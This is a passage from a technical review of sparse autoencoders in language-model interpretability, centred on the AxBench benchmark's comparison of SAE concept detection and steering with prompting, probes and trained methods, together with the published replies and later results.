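The main reply to these results is that detecting known concepts is the wrong test of SAEs. In a position paper for ICML 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the concept is an input from tasks in which it is an output. Training a sycophancy detector is the first kind, because the concept is chosen beforehand. Finding out what makes readers click on a headline is the second kind, and researchers can't train a probe for the answer before they know it. In the title of the first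 version, from June 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues recommended using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, "Not to Act on Known Concepts". In the later version, they drop that phrase and allow that SAEs may also become competitive on known concepts.

Their first main example is a method for generating hypotheses, from a study led by Movva:

1. The researchers train an SAE on embeddings of whole texts.
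2. They select latents that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline.
3. A language model describes each selected latent, and the description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about surprise get more clicks.

According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than simpler methods did, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The simpler methods included selecting coordinates of the raw embeddings, prompting a language model, topic modelling and counting short word sequences. Supporting the defence requires comparisons like this one, in which the alternatives are also used for discovery.

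The other main example is Anthropic's study of how a language model completes a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began that second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers supported this by intervening on the model. They used a close relative of SAEs, so the result supports SAEs only indirectly.

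These two successes provide different evidence about whether latents are real. The headline study is about patterns in headlines, which a latent can reveal whether or not the embedding model uses the latent's direction. The rhyme study's claim is about the model's computation, and the evidence for it comes from the intervention.

The line between known and unknown concepts is also less clear than the defence implies. The researchers first noticed the punctuation shortcut in the ChatGPT dataset through a latent, but the ordinary probe could have revealed it too, even though nobody had trained that probe to detect punctuation. The probe needed labels for human and machine text, but the headline method also needs an outcome to predict. Kantamneni and Engels make the better case for SAEs, which is that a list of separate latents can reveal patterns a single dense direction would blend together.

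Peng, Movva and colleagues add that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that protest headlines get more clicks, the researcher can have people or a language model mark every headline about protests and test the idea without the SAE. This works even if the latent missed half of those headlines, whereas a detector that relied on the latent would get that half wrong.

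The check works only for concepts that the SAE helps someone notice. If the dictionary has no latent for protests, or splits the concept among latents that each predict clicks too weakly to be selected, the method produces no hypothesis about protests to check. This matters less to a social scientist who wants a few good ideas than to an auditor who wants to know that nothing important is missing.

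## Do sparse autoencoders detect and steer concepts as well as prompting does?

A probe only reads a model's activations, but many people hope that SAEs can also change what a model writes, by strengthening a latent during generation. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began bringing up the bridge in its answers. A user can also get a model to talk about the bridge by asking for that in the prompt.

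*AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, compared SAEs with prompting and several trained methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

### How AxBench works

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written labels for SAE latents. A label might read "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Wu and colleagues took 500 labels for each of two layers in each of two models, giving four sets of concepts. GPT-4o-mini then wrote short texts with and without each concept. Each concept has 144 labelled training texts, half of which contain it, and about 72 test texts. The test texts include hard negatives, which use related words in another sense. For baseball bats, a hard negative could be about the animal.

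In the detection task, a method scores every token of a test text, and the highest token score becomes the score for the whole text. Wu and colleagues report the AUC.

In the steering task, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept while the method pushes it towards the concept. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose how hard to push and the other five for the final score. GPT-4o-mini judges each answer and gives 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

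score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

It counts as 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. Suppose the instruction asks for advice on sleeping better and the concept is baseball:

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "baseball" over and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| good advice, no baseball | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| good advice, clumsy mention of baseball | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
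| good advice built around baseball | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With an ordinary mean, a method that did nothing would score 1.33. With the harmonic mean, a method scores 0 if it ignores the concept or ruins the text by forcing the concept in. Averages are also easier to interpret, because each answer scores either 0 or at least 1. A method that averages 0.19 has therefore produced an acceptable answer at most 19% of the time.

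### The rival methods

For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Fine-tuning changes the model using the training texts that contain the concept. LoRA trains small additions to the weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations.

The remaining methods in the comparison each use a single direction w in activation space. They detect a concept from the dot product of an activation x with w, and steer by adding a multiple of w to the activations. They differ in how they find w.

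Difference of means takes the average activation over tokens from positive texts and subtracts the average over tokens from negative texts:

w = mean(x, concept present) − mean(x, concept absent)

If the positive activations are (3, 1) and (5, 1) and the negative ones are (1, 1) and (1, 3), the means are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and w is (3, −1).

A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier trained on the same examples. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains a single direction, w, to both detect and steer a concept. During training, the method adds w to the model's activations, more strongly if w detects the concept in the text, and adjusts w to make the model more likely to write the positive examples.

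The SAE uses a different w for each task. It detects a concept with a latent's activation and steers with that latent's decoder vector, scaled by the latent's maximum activation. It uses the latent whose Neuronpedia label supplied the concept, and no labelled examples. In a variant called SAE-A, the researchers instead pick the latent that best separates the training texts.

### Good detectors that can't steer

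Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* gives the scores for most of these methods on both tasks. The table shows average detection scores over all four sets of concepts and steering scores for Gemma 2 9B, including the fine-tuning results from the original paper:

| Method | Labelled examples? | Detection (AUC) | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | 0.929 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
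| LoReFT | yes | – | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | yes | – | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | yes | 0.938 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | yes | 0.942 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | no | 0.695 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A, latent chosen with examples | yes | 0.917 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting steers far better than the other methods, and the SAE ranks near the bottom. On the 2B model, even prompting scored only about 0.7, and the SAE scored between 0.15 and 0.18.

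On the detection task, a classifier that only counts the words in a text, without using the model's activations, has an average AUC of 0.914, almost the same as SAE-A. So even with the hard negatives, a classifier can get most of the answers right from vocabulary alone, and a high detection score is weak evidence of what a direction means inside the model.

The linear probe is among the best detectors and the worst at steering. For example, suppose the first number in an activation is the concept's strength plus some unrelated quantity, and the second number is the unrelated quantity alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the concept's strength exactly, so a good probe learns the direction (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first number, so adding (1, −1) to steer also changes the second number unnecessarily. Difference of means finds the right steering direction, (1, 0),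 as long as the unrelated quantity has the same average in texts with and without the concept. This may be part of why it steers better than the probe in AxBench. The same difference between detecting and steering directions is why researchers steer with an SAE's decoder vectors and not its encoder directions.

### Was the comparison fair?

AxBench takes its concepts from the SAE's own labels, which both helps and hurts the SAE. It helps because every concept in the test supposedly has a latent, whereas in ordinary use the SAE might lack the concept someone wants, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. It hurts because the labels are often wrong. If a latent labelled "baseball" really responds to scores and statistics, steering with it will fail the baseball test even if the latent is a good feature. A wrong label doesn't affect the other methods,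 because they don't use the latent.

SAE-A, which uses labelled examples to choose the latent, raises the average detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAE's deficit in detection comes from poor matches between latents and labels. Steering did not improve. Poor labels may still contribute to the low steering scores, because SAE-A picks latents that detect well, and the probe results show that good detectors can be useless for steering.

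The trained methods had an advantage over the SAE because they had 144 labelled texts for each concept and it had none. Working without labels is the SAE's main attraction. But the difference in labels can't explain why the SAE lost to prompting, which also needs no labels, only a description of the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that prompting is an unfair baseline because Gemma's makers trained it to follow instructions. That would be a good objection if the question were which method reveals most about the model. But for someone who just wants to control the output, prompting is the obvious thing to try, and Stanford's *On representation steering* (2025) recommends always trying it first.

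The standard AxBench test also allows only one latent per concept, so it can't reward an SAE for a concept that needs several. After feature splitting, a single latent may cover only part of the concept and steer the model towards an unusual version of it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents by the usual statistical scores is suboptimal for steering, and that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer about as well as one another. It suggests adding such split latents to the selection.

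### Choosing latents by their effects

In the best-known reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. A latent's label describes the text that activates it, but steering depends on the latent's effect on the model's output, which can be quite different.

Arad and colleagues measure both. They start by multiplying a latent's decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token predictions. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a list of the 20 tokens that the latent most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens where the latent fires most strongly that also appear on this list. To compute the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), strengthen the latent a great deal, and find whichever of the 20 tokens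 now ranks highest among the model's predictions:

output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

They subtract the same quantity for the model without steering, which is usually close to zero. Because the vocabulary is large, the first factor is nearly 1 for any token with a realistic chance of coming next, so the score is roughly that token's probability.

One latent at layer 8, which fired on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and the tokens it promoted were forms of "hair". Steering with it at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

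In a random sample of latents from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have high output scores but input scores near zero, and in between both scores were low. Few latents had high scores on both.

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how often the promoted tokens appeared in steered text. Without any selection, a text contained about 0.5 to 0.6 of them on average. Among latents with an output score of at least 0.9, it contained 1.1 to 1.4. This is nearly circular, since the output score already measures whether steering makes those same tokens more likely. AxBench is a better test because its judge looks for the labelled concept:

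| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues' rerun, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's abstract reports a two- to threefold gain, which is true relative to the scores in AxBench. Relative to the team's own rerun, selecting latents multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench was already present in the rerun, before the team removed any latents.

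Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they drew different instructions or because judge models are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging is another likely cause. AxBench computes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five answers and then took the harmonic mean. For example, if one answer repeats "baseball" (2, 0, 0) and another ignores it (0, 2, 2), AxBench's method scores both 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives (1, 1, 1), which scores 1. Averaging first can never lower the result, so the new SAE scores aren't strictly comparable with other methods' old scores, though the paper and the leaderboard list them together.

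Removing latents that fail the threshold also removes their concepts from the sparse autoencoder's average, while the scores for prompting and ReFT-r1 still cover all 500 concepts. In the sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, for example because a few typical words express them. Testing this would require scoring prompting and ReFT-r1 on the same concepts. The method also can't help a user who wants to steer towards one of the removed concepts.

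The reply still makes the important point that latents differ enormously in how they affect the output, which the usual labels don't reveal but a single pass through the model does. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) adopts the same idea. It shortlists latents that promote the keywords of a reasoning strategy, then tests each on a small validation set and keeps the one that controls the model best.

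### Finding the right labels

Jørgensen and Hansen gave the same SAEs new labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fire often in posts with a given tag and rarely in other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum. They ran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B with these pairs, choosing the best steering strength for each latent separately.

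On several forums, the latents scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen call this "still not fully competitive with prompting", which is more modest than their title, *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. They also scored 100 random latents using the original Neuronpedia labels and got results close to AxBench's. This supports AxBench's low figure for unselected latents and suggests that Arad and colleagues' rerun produced higher scores because of how they ran the evaluation.

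The comparison with LoRA is imperfect because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and the SAE on short, popular tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, so LoRA might have too. Choosing the 50 best pairs also makes the test concepts depend on the SAE. The result shows that the dictionary contains some latents that steer well towards a nameable topic, but not that a user could name a topic and expect to find a latent for it.

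The rating for concept presence alone is more informative about the latents. On this rating, prompting scored far above the SAE when latents were chosen using Neuronpedia labels, but the new labels mostly closed the gap. So when a latent's label is right, strengthening the latent usually brings the concept into the text. The remaining gap in overall scores must come mainly from damage to the rest of the answer, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage".

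Steering got only slightly worse when they selected latents without using the output score, which conflicts with Arad and colleagues' account. Latents that matched a human tag well seemed to affect the output even when they had not been directly checked for that effect.

The judge model adds some uncertainty to all of these scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that clearly contained the concept but received a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students rated answers somewhat more generously than the judge model did, but didn't clearly favour any one steering method.

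### Has the ranking changed?

By 2026, trained steering methods had caught up with prompting in several settings, but the SAE had not. The best scores below come from the official leaderboard, the original AxBench results and Wizwand, a website that collects published benchmark results. The Wizwand pages used are *Concept Steering on AXBENCH D_L20^G9B* and the corresponding pages for the small Gemma model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

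| Model and layer | Prompting | Best trained method | Best SAE result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.803 (PrOSV) | 0.177 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.742 (HyperSteer) | 0.151 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 1.091 (HyperSteer) | 0.546 (selected latents) |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 (LoReFT) | 0.470 (selected latents) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32 | 1.060 | 1.102 (PrOSV) | – |

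Bao and colleagues' PrOSV adds a trained vector only while the model reads the prompt, not while it writes, which does less harm to the text. HyperSteer trains a second network that reads a description of the concept and produces a steering vector for it. It beats prompting on the leaderboard, but those figures probably come from descriptions it had seen in training. *HyperSteer* (2025) reports that the method falls slightly behind prompting on descriptions it hasn't seen.

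Prompting is also vulnerable to jailbreaks, a weakness these scores don't measure. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors to suppress concepts as well as add them. The vectors still worked against jailbreak prompts that made the model ignore a written instruction. This is a reason to steer through activations, but the vectors were trained on labelled data and did not come from an SAE.

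The newest SAE entry on the leaderboard, the 2026 method SAELogits, scores 0.351 at layer 31. This is below the 0.387 that Arad and colleagues got without selection, which is another reason to give little weight to small differences between teams.

SAEs can beat prompting on narrower tasks. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) tested whether steering could make a model produce seven kinds of question. For most of the seven, steering produced the intended kind more reliably than a written instruction did, with scores above 0.9 out of 1 for four of them. Fluency fell as the steering got stronger, as it does in AxBench. A kind of question may be harder to convey in an instruction than a topic like baseball, so prompting's lead in AxBench could depend on which concepts were tested.

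### What steering can show about a latent

When a latent steers well, its direction affects the model's output in the way its label predicts. As with the Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, this is good evidence that the direction matters to the output, but not that it is one of the model's own units. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Wizwand lists a score of 0.905 for PrOSV and 0.546 for selected latents. Training adjusted PrOSV's vectors until they worked, so their higher score doesn't make them units of the model. The editing test on RAVEL supports a similar conclusion, because SAEs whose decoder vectors were kept near random directions scored as well as ordinary ones.

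Failure to steer is even weaker evidence. A model may use a direction to represent its input without that direction making any particular word more likely. The "primary" latent seems to work this way. Strengthening it made the model continue as though the last word had been "primary". That is a sensible effect for a feature that represents the current word, but AxBench would count it as a failure. Steering also tends to use much larger activations than the model normally produces, so the text can become incoherent even if the direction is correct.

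A latent can also predict the model's behaviour without causing it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected latents with large coefficients in a regression and then steered with them. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects. Across the paper's four sets of results, the effect had the opposite sign from the coefficient in 21% to 50% of the pairs tested. Such a latent may still suggest a useful hypothesis about the data, as defenders of SAEs for discovery argue, but the regression alone doesn't show what the model does with the latent.

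This makes selection by output score a poor way to judge a whole dictionary. It keeps latents like "hair", which make the model more likely to output particular words, and removes latents like "primary", which represent what is in the input. That is the right choice for steering, but an auditor who wants to know what a model has detected in a document may need the removed latents.
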